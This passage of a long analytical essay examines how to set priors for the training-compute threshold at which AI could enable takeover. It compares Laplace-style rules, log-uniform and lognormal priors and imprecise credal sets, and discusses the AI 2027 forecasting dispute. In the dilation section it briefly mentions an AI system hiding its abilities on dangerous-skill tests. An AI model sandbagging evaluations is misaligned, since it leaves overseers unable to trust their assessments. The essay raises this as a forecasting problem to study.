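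Davidson accepts that his rule suits only people who have no upper limit in mind. In his example, someone knows that 10^20 FLOP are too few for AGI and is 90% confident that 10^40 are enough. If each order of magnitude is a trial, the rule then makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23 FLOP. This happens because the rule has a long tail, so it can leave only 10% of the probability beyond 10^40 if it puts most of the rest near the start. For someone with an upper limit, he recommends the log-uniform prior instead. That seems right when the limit is proven, but neither rule is satisfactory for a rough anchor, because the log-uniform prior gives no probability to thresholds above b and Davidson's rule doesn't use b at all.

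### What counts as a trial

An obvious objection is that nobody can say what counts as a trial at building AGI. Research does not come in separate attempts, and a year is an arbitrary unit. This is a problem for Laplace's rule because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length. Under the rule, the probability of AGI within the first ten years of AI research is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) also aims to correct a problem with applying the rule naively to periods of time.

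Davidson responds by choosing the length of a trial and the first-trial probability together. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance in the first 20 years. With v = 1, the first-trial probability has to be 1/181 for one-year trials and 1/2161 for one-month trials. After 64 years of failure, both versions give a 6.2% chance of success in the next 16 years. The monthly version has twelve times as many trials, but each has about a twelfth of the chance of success, so the arbitrary choice of trial length does not affect the forecast.

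This works for dividing the same quantity into smaller pieces, but the forecaster still has to choose the quantity, and Davidson's results run from 4% for calendar years to 15% for computation. He also has to choose whether each trial adds an equal amount or an equal percentage. He defines a research trial as a 1% increase in total research effort because he is unsure of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. If the field is growing, counting each researcher's year of work as a separate trial would concentrate the probability around a particular period, which he considers unreasonable for someone so uncertain. His rule therefore also assumes a logarithmic scale.

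### Probability held back for "impossible"

Under each of these rules, anyone who keeps increasing the effort is certain to succeed eventually. But some problems have no solution. A forecaster can allow for this by reserving a probability r for "impossible" at the start. Let S be the chance that T would lie above z if T exists. After failure up to z, the probability of "impossible" is

r / (r + (1 − r)S).

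Failures lower S, so the share of probability outside the box grows. With r = 20% and a box from 10^23 to 10^43, that share reaches 33% after failure up to 10^33, 56% after 10^39 and 83% after 10^42. After failure up to 10^39, the chance that T lies in the box's remaining four orders of magnitude is therefore 44%, whereas it would be 100% if r were zero.

The same arithmetic applies if the reserve stands for "above b", so a reserve is a simple way to express partial trust in a rough anchor. Davidson uses one this way when he tries a log-uniform prior between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP and sets aside 20% for higher values. But the size of the reserve is also a judgement, and late estimates are sensitive to it. With r = 5%, the figure of 44% becomes 79%.

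The probability reserved for "impossible" grows faster when the failures are more surprising. If a forecaster starts with 20% on "impossible" and otherwise uses yearly trials with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures up to 2020 raise that 20% only to 23%. Davidson compares two more cases in the Effective Altruism Forum post that shares the introduction to his Open Philanthropy report. A first-trial probability of 1/100 raises it to 29% and leaves a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule raises it to more than 90% and leaves less than a 2% chance. The forecaster who was more optimistic at the start ends up giving AGI a lower chance because, if AGI was supposed to be easy, the best explanation for 64 years of failure is that it is impossible.

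Davidson treats such large shifts as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20. He also thinks the reserve for AGI should start fairly small, because the human brain shows that a generally intelligent system can exist. He sets it at 10% in his central estimate.

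## Objections: choice of scale, soft endpoints and whether ignorance is a probability

A forecaster who doubts the upper anchor can reserve some probability for thresholds above b, but still spreads the rest over orders of magnitude of computation. Computation is only one way to measure AI progress. Someone worried about takeover wants to know how capable a system has to be, and capability has no natural unit.

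### Compute, task length and test scores

Researchers usually choose a measure of capability because it ranks AI models in the right order, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The distance between two scores need not mean anything. If only the order matters, a forecaster can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. A uniform distribution over the rescaled range can then give the lower half of the original range almost any probability.

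The log-uniform prior survives some changes of measure. Let M(x) be the capability that x FLOP buys. A prior that is log-uniform in x is an even spread over log x. It is also an even spread over log M only if equal steps in log x always produce equal steps in log M, so that

log M = c + k log x,

which makes M proportional to x^k. A power law has to link the two measures, and no other increasing function will do.

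One measure of capability seems to grow roughly in step with the logarithm of training compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long people need for the software tasks that a system completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares this task length with training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. On logarithmic axes the points lie near a straight line with a slope of 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the tasks about 2.8 times as long. If that held from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP, that range would contain about 30 doublings of task length, 15 of them below 10^33. T would then have a 50% chance of lying below 10^33 whether probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of compute or over doublings of task length.

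But the data cover about four orders of magnitude, and the gap covers twenty. Whitfill and colleagues also see some evidence that the line bends, with each further order of magnitude of compute adding less. The AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), expects the line to bend upward instead, because AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so task length should at some point rise to infinity.

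An invented example shows how much a bend can matter. The anchors and the 30 doublings stay the same, but each doubling takes up 10% less of the logarithmic compute scale than the one before. The first doubling then takes two orders of magnitude of compute and the last takes a tenth of an order of magnitude. Only 6.2 of the 30 doublings lie below 10^33 FLOP, so a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over doublings of task length gives T a 21% chance of being below that level. If each doubling instead takes up 10% more than the one before, 23.3 doublings lie below 10^33 and the chance is 78%. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute gives 50% in both cases. If task length becomes infinite before compute reaches b, the scale of doublings has no upper end, so probability cannot be spread evenly over it.

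The disagreement is worse when the prior is spread over test scores. Fogelson and colleagues derive from standard scaling laws that a model's error rate, once it is small, falls as a power of compute, halving with each roughly 90-fold increase. Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions wrong at 10^23 FLOP. It would then get 0.29% wrong at 10^33 and 0.008% wrong at 10^43. A log-uniform prior over error rates gives T a 50% chance of lying below 10^33. A uniform prior over the share of correct answers, or over its logarithm, gives 97%, because that share rises from 90% to 99.7% in the lower half of the range and by only about 0.3 percentage points in the upper half.

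The choice of scale also arises in work that uses log-uniform distributions. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that AI software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI automates AI research. It puts log-uniform distributions over the parameters of its model. A log-uniform distribution over the efficiency gain itself gives a 50% chance that the limit lies within 11 orders of magnitude, while one over the number of orders of magnitude gives a 62% chance.

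### Can causes settle the scale?

To choose between scales, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* that we apply the principle of indifference to the variable that explains the others. In his example, Sue drives 100 miles in somewhere between one and two hours. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a one-half chance that she took less than an hour and a half, while spreading it evenly over her average speed, which lies between 50 and 100 miles per hour, gives two thirds. Huemer chooses two thirds because her speed explains how long the trip took.

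This rule favors capability over compute, even though capability has no unit. Takeover requires a certain amount of compute because it requires certain abilities and training produces those abilities at a certain rate. The required capability therefore explains the required compute. The rule may seem to favor compute because training makes a system capable, but T is the threshold for takeover, not a property of a system.

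Huemer also spreads probability evenly over speed rather than its logarithm, but his rule for choosing a variable doesn't determine whether equal differences or equal ratios should get equal probability. A log-uniform prior gives Sue a 58% chance whether one starts from time or speed, because a power law links them. He accepts that sometimes neither variable explains the other, and that the probability may then be indeterminate.

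A better argument for a logarithmic scale is that required compute is a product of several factors, but this doesn't justify spreading probability evenly over that scale. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the sum of many independent uncertain amounts tends towards a bell curve. A forecaster who relies on this argument should use something closer to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of required compute follows a bell curve.

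### Anchors that may be wrong

A lognormal distribution has no hard ends, which suits rough anchors. We can test how much the ends of the log-uniform prior matter by moving its upper anchor, b. With anchors of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the first four orders of magnitude get 20% of the probability. Raising b by three orders of magnitude lowers this to 17%, and raising it by six lowers it to 15%. Lowering b by three or six raises it to 24% or 29%. The highest value of b is a trillion times the lowest, but the probability changes only by a factor of about two.

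Estimates at the upper end of the range are more sensitive to the choice of the upper anchor, b. The chance that T exceeds 10^43 is zero with the original anchor, 13% if b is 10^46 and 23% if b is 10^49.

Jaynes separates information that excludes part of a range from "gentle" information that only makes part of it unlikely. One of his examples is that a quantity has at least a 90% probability of being above 10. Anyone can check whether a given prior agrees with this statement, but he admits that it is less clear how it could lead to a unique prior.

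Rough anchors leave the same freedom. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that T is below 10^23 and a 10% chance that it is above 10^43. Jaynes's own method, maximum entropy, selects the most spread-out distribution that fits this information. If someone chooses a logarithmic scale, the result is a staircase, with 80% of the probability spread evenly between the anchors and 10% spread evenly on each side. The staircase also needs outer limits, set here at 10^13 and 10^53 for illustration. A lognormal distribution with a median of 10^33 and a standard deviation of 7.8 orders of magnitude fits the same two anchors.

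The four orders of magnitude above 10^23 get 20% of the probability under the log-uniform prior, 16% under the staircase and 12% under the lognormal. The drop from 20% to 16% comes from allowing for error in the anchors. The further drop to 12% comes from the bell curve, which moves probability from near the anchors towards the middle.

| Chance that T lies in the next four orders of magnitude | Log-uniform | Staircase | Lognormal |
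|---|---|---|---|
| After failure up to 10^23 FLOP | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| After failure up to 5×10^26 | 25% | 21% | 22% |
| After failure up to 10^33 | 40% | 32% | 39% |
| After failure up to 10^39 | 100% | 62% | 55% |
| After failure up to 10^43 | no answer | 40% | 64% |

If the largest known training run counts as a failure, the second row applies, and the three priors almost agree. A forecaster asking about the next few orders of magnitude can therefore use the log-uniform prior without worrying much about its sharp edges. The prior's shape matters when failures approach the upper anchor. Failure up to 10^43 rules out every value the log-uniform prior allowed, and the staircase prior's 40% then depends entirely on where someone set the outer limit.

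No formula determines how much probability belongs outside the anchors. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project started with the group's model of when AI will fully automate coding, then adjusted its output for factors the model leaves out, including possible mistakes in the model. The adjustment moved the median about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years, from 2062 to 2085.

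### Norton's account of ignorance

Norton would reject all three curves as descriptions of complete ignorance. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a question should have the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible, which no probability distribution can represent.

One objection starts from an example by the economist John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle of indifference gives each country a probability of one third. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, we still have no reason to prefer either of the two remaining answers, so each gets one half. The probability of France has risen from one third to one half although we learned nothing.

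Most philosophers blame the principle of indifference for this contradiction, but Norton blames the assumption that beliefs must be probabilities. Without that assumption, France can keep a single degree of belief, which he calls I, whether the alternatives are France and the British Isles or France, Ireland and Great Britain. The British Isles match France in the first case and Ireland matches France in the second, so "Ireland or Great Britain" gets the same degree of belief as Ireland alone. Further merging and splitting gives I to every contingent outcome. Probabilities can't behave this way because they add up. If Ireland and Great Britain each have probability p, the British Isles have probability 2p, which equals p only if p is zero.

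One could object to the merging step on the grounds that two countries together may seem likelier than one, simply because there are two. Norton grants that the step is less secure when the two descriptions are not symmetric, and he has a second argument that does not rely on it.

Someone completely ignorant about T has no more reason to believe "T is below 10^28 FLOP" than its negation, so both deserve the same degree of belief. If degrees of belief are probabilities, each must be one half. "T is below 10^33 FLOP" also gets one half for the same reason, which leaves zero probability for the range from 10^28 to 10^33. But the person is equally ignorant about whether T lies in that range, so it should get one half too.

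Arguments from symmetry run into the same problem. A distribution that represents complete ignorance would have to stay the same when the anchors are swapped, whether values are compared by ratio or by difference. With anchors of 10^23 and 10^43, the ratio swap puts the median at 10^33 and the difference swap puts it at about 5×10^42, so no probability can lie between those two values. Norton proves that if one swap always gives a smaller value than another, repeating this reasoning removes the probability from the entire range.

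Jaynes had noticed the difficulty. In a 1973 paper that Norton quotes, he suggests that the wine and water puzzle has so many symmetries that "no solution can conform" to them all. In his 2003 book, he omits this admission and says that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton considers this circular, because the only evidence of vagueness is that Jaynes's method gives no answer.

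Under Norton's strict test, a symmetry must undo itself when applied twice. Jaynes's change of units fails this test directly, but it can be split into two steps that each pass. Replacing x with 1/x, then dividing q by the result, gives qx. Norton himself justifies a shift along a line in the same way, by splitting it into two reflections. Jaynes's derivation can therefore pass the test if a person is as ignorant about 1/T as about T. But this only adds another symmetry to a list that is already too long for any probability distribution to satisfy.

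Norton allows at best a "partial ignorance prior". We can assign equal probabilities only if we know enough to say which outcomes to treat as equal, so a log-uniform prior needs positive reasons for using a log scale.

### The objective Bayesian reply

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, illustrates how a single distribution can fail to distinguish ignorance from evidence against a claim. Spreading probability evenly over 20,000 plausible lengths for Shakespeare's *The Tempest* gives a probability of 1 in 20,000 to the claim that the play has exactly 16,633 words. The claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film also gets a very low probability, but we have strong evidence against that claim and no evidence either way about the word count. Benétreau-Dupin therefore replaces the single distribution with a credal set.

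Objective Bayesians keep the single distribution. The University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism* summarises the philosopher Jon Williamson's version, in which beliefs should be probabilities, should fit whatever the evidence establishes about objective chances, and should otherwise avoid values near 0 or 1. Norton assumes that a degree of belief matches the support the evidence gives. Williamson denies this, and a Mathematical Association of America review of his book quotes his view that probabilities are "determined by more than evidence alone". On his view, a 50% belief that T is below 10^33 can be a cautious basis for action, even if the evidence gives no definite support to either side.

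This reply has force because Norton's state of ignorance is hard to use. He accepts that its degrees of belief don't add like probabilities and can't be updated in the ordinary Bayesian way. A government that held the same degree of belief in every possible value of T could not weigh the expected cost of preparing for any one value, or use Bayes's rule to learn from a failed training run.

But caution alone does not determine which scale to use. Williamson defines probabilities over the sentences of a person's language, and one forecaster may describe thresholds in orders of magnitude of compute while another uses doublings of task length. Both can be as noncommittal as their language allows and still assign different probabilities, as with the 50% and 21% in the invented example above. *Invariant Equivocation* notes that objective Bayesians disagree about what it means to be maximally noncommittal.

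## Using a set of distributions instead of one

A forecaster who finds more than one scale reasonable and cannot choose between them can keep a distribution for each. In the invented example above, the forecaster could then put the chance that T lies below 10^33 FLOP at 21% to 50%.

The philosopher Isaac Levi called a set of probability distributions used this way a credal set, and the statistician Peter Walley wrote an influential book on the subject in 1991. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the upper probability of an event is 36%, the lower probability that it doesn't happen is 64%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. When evidence arrives, the forecaster updates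 every distribution by the ordinary rule and takes the new lower and upper probabilities from the updated set.

Much of the appeal of using a set of distributions comes from the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. The log-uniform prior between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP gives a 20% chance that the threshold T lies in the first four orders of magnitude, the same as the chance that a fair ten-sided die lands on 1 or 2. But we know a great deal about dice and very little about T, so Joyce would assign exactly 20% to the die roll and a range of probabilities to T falling in that interval.

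People who prefer a single distribution reply that it already captures the difference between the two cases. A thousand more rolls would barely change the 20% for the die, while one surprising training run could change the 20% for T a lot. The reply is fair but does not explain why many people would rather bet on the die.

### What the anchors allow by themselves

Gong and Meng (2021) describe what happens when statisticians ask an expert for a prior. The expert is "quite sure" that some quantity lies between 1 and 2 but has "no idea" how it is distributed between those values. The statisticians then assume a uniform distribution because their methods require one.

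A credal set can represent what a forecaster knows without adding assumptions. If the forecaster knows only that T lies between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the set contains every distribution on that range. Some of these distributions put all their probability between 10^23 and 10^27 and others put none there, so the lower probability of that interval is 0 and the upper probability is 1. The same is true of any other interval that covers only part of the range.

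The full set also avoids the problem with scales. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, says that someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat intervals of equal size alike, and should also suspend judgement about any other variable that describes the same quantity. The wine and water puzzle showed that no single distribution can do both, but the full set can, because rewriting every possible distribution in terms of 1/T gives every possible distribution again. The full set comes close to what Norton wanted from a description of ignorance.

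But a range from 0 to 1 is useless as a forecast, so a forecaster has to add judgements to narrow it. The table adds them one at a time.

| What the forecaster accepts besides the anchors | Chance that T lies between 10^23 and 10^27 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% |
| The median is 10^33 | 0% to 50% |
| Also, no order of magnitude gets more than 10% | 0% to 40% |
| Also, every order of magnitude gets at least 2.5% | 10% to 35% |
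| Every order of magnitude gets the same | 20% |

The 35% comes from the lower half of the range, which holds 50% of the probability. At least 15 percentage points of that must go to the six orders of magnitude from 10^27 to 10^33, which leaves at most 35%.

Weak judgements may not narrow the range of probabilities at all. The Global Priorities Project's 30% test still allows 0% to 100% here, because a distribution with 25% on each of four orders of magnitude would pass. Once the set of distributions is narrow enough to be useful, the range again depends on the choice of scale. The limits of 10% and 2.5% apply to orders of magnitude of compute, and a forecaster who set the same kind of limits on doublings of task length would get a different range.

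### A set that is mostly log-uniform

A forecaster who finds the log-uniform prior reasonable but doesn't fully trust it could use a set of distributions. Each one spreads 80% of its probability log-uniformly between 10^23 and 10^43 and puts the other 20% anywhere, even above 10^43. Statisticians call this a contaminated prior.

The log-uniform part contributes 0.8 × 20%, or 16%, to the probability of the first four orders of magnitude. The total ranges from 16% to 36%, depending on how much of its remaining 20% each distribution puts there.

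If attempts up to 10^33 fail, the log-uniform part loses half of its 80 percentage points, and 16 of the remaining 40 lie in the next four orders of magnitude. The members of the set differ in where they put the other 20 points. A member that put them all in the next four orders of magnitude now gives a 36/60, or 60%, chance that the threshold lies there. A member that put them all higher gives 16/60, or about 27%. A member that put them all below 10^33 loses them and gives 16/40, or 40%, the same as the log-uniform distribution alone.

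| Chance that T lies in the next four orders of magnitude | Log-uniform prior | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|
| At 10^23 FLOP | 20% | 16% to 36% |
| After failure up to 5×10^26 | 25% | 19% to 42% |
| After failure up to 10^33 | 40% | 27% to 60% |
| After failure up to 10^39 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| After failure up to 10^43 | no answer | 0% to 100% |

The range widens as evidence comes in because failures shrink the part of the belief that the forecaster could specify, while the part they could not specify may not shrink at all. After failure up to 10^33, the unspecified part can make up a third of what remains, and after failure up to 10^43 it is all that remains. By then the forecaster's reasons for expecting T below 10^43 have turned out to be wrong, so 0% to 100% is an honest range to give.

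Other evidence narrows the range of probabilities across the set. At the start, the distributions give T a 40% to 60% chance of lying below 10^33. If researchers then observe something nine times as likely when T is below 10^33 as when it is above, the range becomes 86% to 93%.

### Sets that never learn

With the full set, by contrast, such an observation changes individual members' probabilities but not their overall range. A member that gave T a 50% chance of lying below 10^33 moves to 90%, one at 10% moves to 50%, and one at 1% moves to 8%. Every member moves except those at exactly 0 or 1, but the updated probabilities still cover every value from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A failed attempt does show that T is above some value z, but the full set still gives no information about where above z the threshold lies.

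Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses Joyce's example of a coin of unknown bias. If you start with a set containing every distribution over the bias, at least one of them will still give heads a 99% probability on the next flip even after 500 heads in a thousand flips, which looks like excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair. Joyce accepts this. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", he writes, because learning requires some earlier view of how data should change your mind.

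Joyce also mentions, without endorsing it, that one could restore learning by dropping the members that rule out any range of possible biases and those that start out nearly certain of heads or tails. Vallinder proves that this does not work. Suppose the set keeps only members whose initial probability of heads is between 10% and 90%. One of them starts at 85% and responds to new flips as if 5,100 heads and 900 tails had already been observed. After the thousand flips, its probability of heads is 5,600 out of 7,000, or 80%. For any value between 10% and 90%, and any run of flips, one can construct a member that responds slowly enough to the flips to end up at that value.

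The set can learn if there is a limit on the total number of these imaginary flips. If no member starts with more than ten, the thousand real flips bring them all to between 49.5% and 50.5%. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads and tails instead, but this does not work. The stubborn member has a ratio of less than six to one, so a limit of nine to one would still allow it.

So a forecaster who uses a set can learn from evidence if none of its distributions is too resistant to evidence, but someone has to decide how much resistance is too much. Vallinder thinks this undermines Joyce's reason for using sets. If the set must contain every distribution that the evidence allows, then before any evidence it must contain practically all of them, and inertia affects nearly every belief a person has. To avoid this, the forecaster has to leave out distributions that the evidence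 allows, which was also the complaint against using a single prior. Bradley, a philosopher who defends sets, also treats inertia as their main alleged problem, but argues that some sets still do better than single distributions on coherence, learning and giving the same answer however a problem is described.

Vallinder's argument seems right, though limited. It implies that a useful credal set for thresholds always depends on judgement as well as evidence. Evidence changes the range of probabilities in the contaminated set because its author put 80% on a particular curve.

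### Dilation

In another odd case, called dilation, a precise probability becomes a range whatever one learns. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed the mathematics of dilation in 1993, and the philosopher Roger White later illustrated it with a coin example, which can be adapted to the threshold T. Somebody who knows whether T is above or below 10^33 paints over both sides of a fair coin. They write the true statement, either "T is below 10^33" or "T is above 10^33", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They flip the coin and it lands with "T is below 10^33" showing.

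Before the flip, the chance of heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads if and only if T is below 10^33, so each member's probability of heads becomes its probability that T is below 10^33. That probability ranges from 40% to 60% under the contaminated set and from 0 to 100% under the full set. The ranges would have been the same if the other sentence had come up.

White thinks this is absurd. Someone who has no idea where T lies seems to learn nothing about a coin by reading a sentence about T. And if they know their probability of heads will become a range whichever side lands up, then apparently they should adopt that range before the flip.

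Joyce replies that the sentence is irrelevant to the coin only for a person who gives T exactly a 50% chance of being below 10^33. For anyone with another opinion, it is evidence about how the coin landed, and the set contains many such opinions. He also denies that the range fully describes the belief, because the two outcomes produce different sets of distributions with the same lowest and highest values. For example, a distribution that gives T an 80% chance of being below 10^33 will give heads 80% if "below" shows and 20% if "above" shows, which average to the original 50%.

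This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but dilation still has a drawback. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information is always worth having for someone with a single distribution, but it can turn a clear decision into an unclear one for someone with a set. Tests of AI systems could have this effect. If nobody knows whether a system hides its abilities, a low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring under some distributions in the set and worrying under others.

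### Acting on a range

A government that has one probability can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. With a credal set, every option has a range of expected losses, and the ranges may overlap. Suppose a threshold in the next four orders of magnitude would cause a loss of 100 if nobody had prepared. Full precautions cost 25 and prevent the loss. A half measure costs 14 and prevents half the loss. The table shows each option's expected loss at the two ends of the contaminated set's initial range and at the log-uniform probability of 20%.

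| Option | If the chance is 16% | If it is 20% | If it is 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Half measure | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| Full precautions | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The log-uniform prior favors doing nothing. There are three well-known rules for choosing with the whole set.

**Maximin expected utility** picks the option whose worst result across the set is least bad. Here the worst results are 36, 32 and 25, so the government takes full precautions.

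**E-admissibility**, Levi's rule, allows any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set. Doing nothing is best if the chance is below 25%, and full precautions are best if it is above 25%, so the rule allows both but excludes the half measure, which is never best.

**Maximality** rules out an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. It allows all three options. The half measure is allowed because it is better than full precautions at 16% and better than doing nothing at 36%.

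Many people's choices fit maximin when they don't know the odds. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution can explain both preferences, since the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. Maximin explains both, because the worst case for "blue" is that none of the marbles are blue and the worst case for "not blue" is that all 60 are.

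The rule is hard to accept when the set is wide. If only the anchors are known, the chance of a threshold in the next four orders of magnitude could be as high as 100%, so a government following the rule that had to choose between doing nothing and full precautions would pay up to 100 to avoid the loss. It would pay as much for protection against any other disaster it couldn't rule out. E-admissibility and maximality have the opposite weakness, because they allow nearly every option when the set is wide, which Williamson calls paralysis. Defenders of sets answer that a rule shouldn't favor one option when the evidence gives no reason to.

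In practice, a wide range is a problem only if it includes the probability at which the best option changes. After failure up to 10^33, the contaminated set's range is 27% to 60%, wider than at the start. But all of it lies above 25%, so full precautions are best under every distribution in the set, and the three rules agree.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste, and Joyce and others think such evidence calls for a range of probabilities. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would still assign an exact probability.

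His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other. In the encyclopedia's version, both are on a coin of unknown bias. Someone who takes bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Someone who takes bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

A person with a single probability p for heads never has a reason to refuse both bets, because A is worth taking if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%. For a person whose range is 0 to 100%, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so refusing A and then B is permissible. Elga concluded that no reasonable decision rule for ranges forbids refusing both, and that probabilities should therefore be exact.

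Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found a kind of rule that does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded the point in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele object that this rule leads to strange choices in other problems. They defend rules that permit refusing both bets but don't require it. They add that the same reasoning would show that no two goods can be incomparable, a conclusion they consider too strong. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's conclusion does not follow if imprecise probabilities are vague in the way that "tall" is.

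One could also choose between whole plans instead of single bets. Taking both bets gains 5 under every distribution in the set, and refusing both gains 0, so maximality rules out refusing both. But this means that someone who has refused A must take B because of that refusal, even though B looks no better than if it had been offered alone.

The problem shrinks as the range of probabilities narrows. If the bets are about whether T lies below 10^33, the contaminated set gives a probability of 40% to 60%, and neither bet has a negative expected value under any member of the set. The forecaster can therefore take both without any special rule. If each bet won 11 instead of 15, each would again have a negative expected value under some members, and taking both would guarantee a gain of 1. So a forecaster with a moderately narrow set risks passing up small certain gains, which seems tolerable.

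### No honest score for a range

Checking the forecasts raises a more practical problem. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.17 for reporting 30%. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if the honest report always has a better expected score than any other.

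Suppose a forecaster reports a range of 16% to 36%. Averaging the penalties for the two ends gives 0.558 if the event happens and 0.078 if it doesn't. A single forecast of 26% gets lower penalties in both cases, 0.548 and 0.068, so a forecaster would have no reason to report the range. If we instead count only the penalty for the end closer to the outcome, a forecaster who believes exactly 26% does better by reporting the range, and one who reports 0% to 100% always gets a penalty of zero.

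Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that changing the formula cannot fix this, since no rule that scores a range with a single number is strictly proper. Roughly, if some exact forecast scores at least as well as the range whatever happens, forecasters have no incentive to report the range. If no exact forecast does, the range scores so well that some people with exact beliefs will report it too. Philosophers have proposed weaker standards, but the question is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

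This matters for AI because a track record is one of the few ways to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Under the usual scoring rules, forecasters can build a track record only if they report exact probabilities instead of ranges, even when the exact numbers are partly arbitrary.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

These questions came up in a 2025 dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon surpasses people at programming and then at research. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) presented six models that arguably fit the same data. Their predictions of when an AI would outperform the best human programmers ranged from less than a year away to never.

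Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections but defended "intuitive adjustments on top of quantitative modeling". DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked him why he used precise probability distributions for these adjustments, a question the two had already discussed on LessWrong.

Lifland argued that forecasting AGI requires estimating some parameters by intuition, and that such estimates are common and often useful, for example in intelligence analysis. DiGiovanni answered that forecasters earn trust in their intuitions through feedback, which is scarce for events this unprecedented. A forecaster who is torn between 40 and 50 for a median, and has no reason to prefer either, should include both and everything between them. This need not lead to total ignorance. DiGiovanni thought there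 was good reason to reject 2060 as a median date for AGI in favor of 2030, but wanted the range to widen gradually as events become less like anything seen before.

Lifland agreed that nobody can determine the parameters precisely, but said he still valued the work because it offered new frameworks for thinking about AI progress and made his team's reasoning visible. He was defending the publication of precise estimates more than precision itself. Another participant argued that exact probabilities and expected value are the right ideal, and that a range wide enough to cover every plausible belief would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. DiGiovanni denied that ranges have to be so wide, especially for everyday decisions.

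DiGiovanni rejects averaging the range, which would turn 10% to 40% into 25%, because it gives equal weight to the reasons for a high number and the reasons for a low one when the forecaster doesn't know how to weigh them. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a 2025 essay by DiGiovanni, distinguishes this indecision from ordinary doubt about a model. A forecaster who doubts a model can still get one number by mixing it with others, but this requires weights, which a forecaster who suspends judgement doesn't have.

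But the ends of a range are also numbers, so choosing them raises the same question. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. The later digits are obviously arbitrary, and 10% to 40% is a more honest forecast than 25.3%. Yet the forecaster would struggle to explain why the range shouldn't be 8% to 45%. One could represent this doubt with a set of sets, and then a set of those. The encyclopedia's pragmatic answer is to stop at the simplest model that serves the purpose.

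DiGiovanni has since written a series of essays on unawareness, which means not having thought of all the possibilities that matter. The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument, and Tremlett and DiGiovanni invited questions from entrants in *AMA* (2026) that July. A week later, Grilo brought Elga's paper into the debate and endorsed its conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026).

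AI thresholds are a clear case of unawareness, since a training method that nobody has thought of could put T far below the level that known methods suggest. As in the contaminated set, a forecaster can allow for this by leaving part of the probability unspecified, but has little basis for deciding how much to leave unspecified. With 5% unspecified, the chance that T lies in the four orders of magnitude above the largest known training run is 23% to 29%. With 30% unspecified, it is 16% to 51%.

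## What log-uniform priors have done in cosmology, climate science and the search for alien life

Nobody has seen an AI threshold of this kind crossed, so there is no AI data to test these priors against. But cosmologists, climate scientists and researchers who study the odds of alien life have all had to choose a prior for a quantity known only to lie within wide limits. In some of these cases, better measurements later showed how much the choice had mattered.

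### Gravitational waves from the early universe

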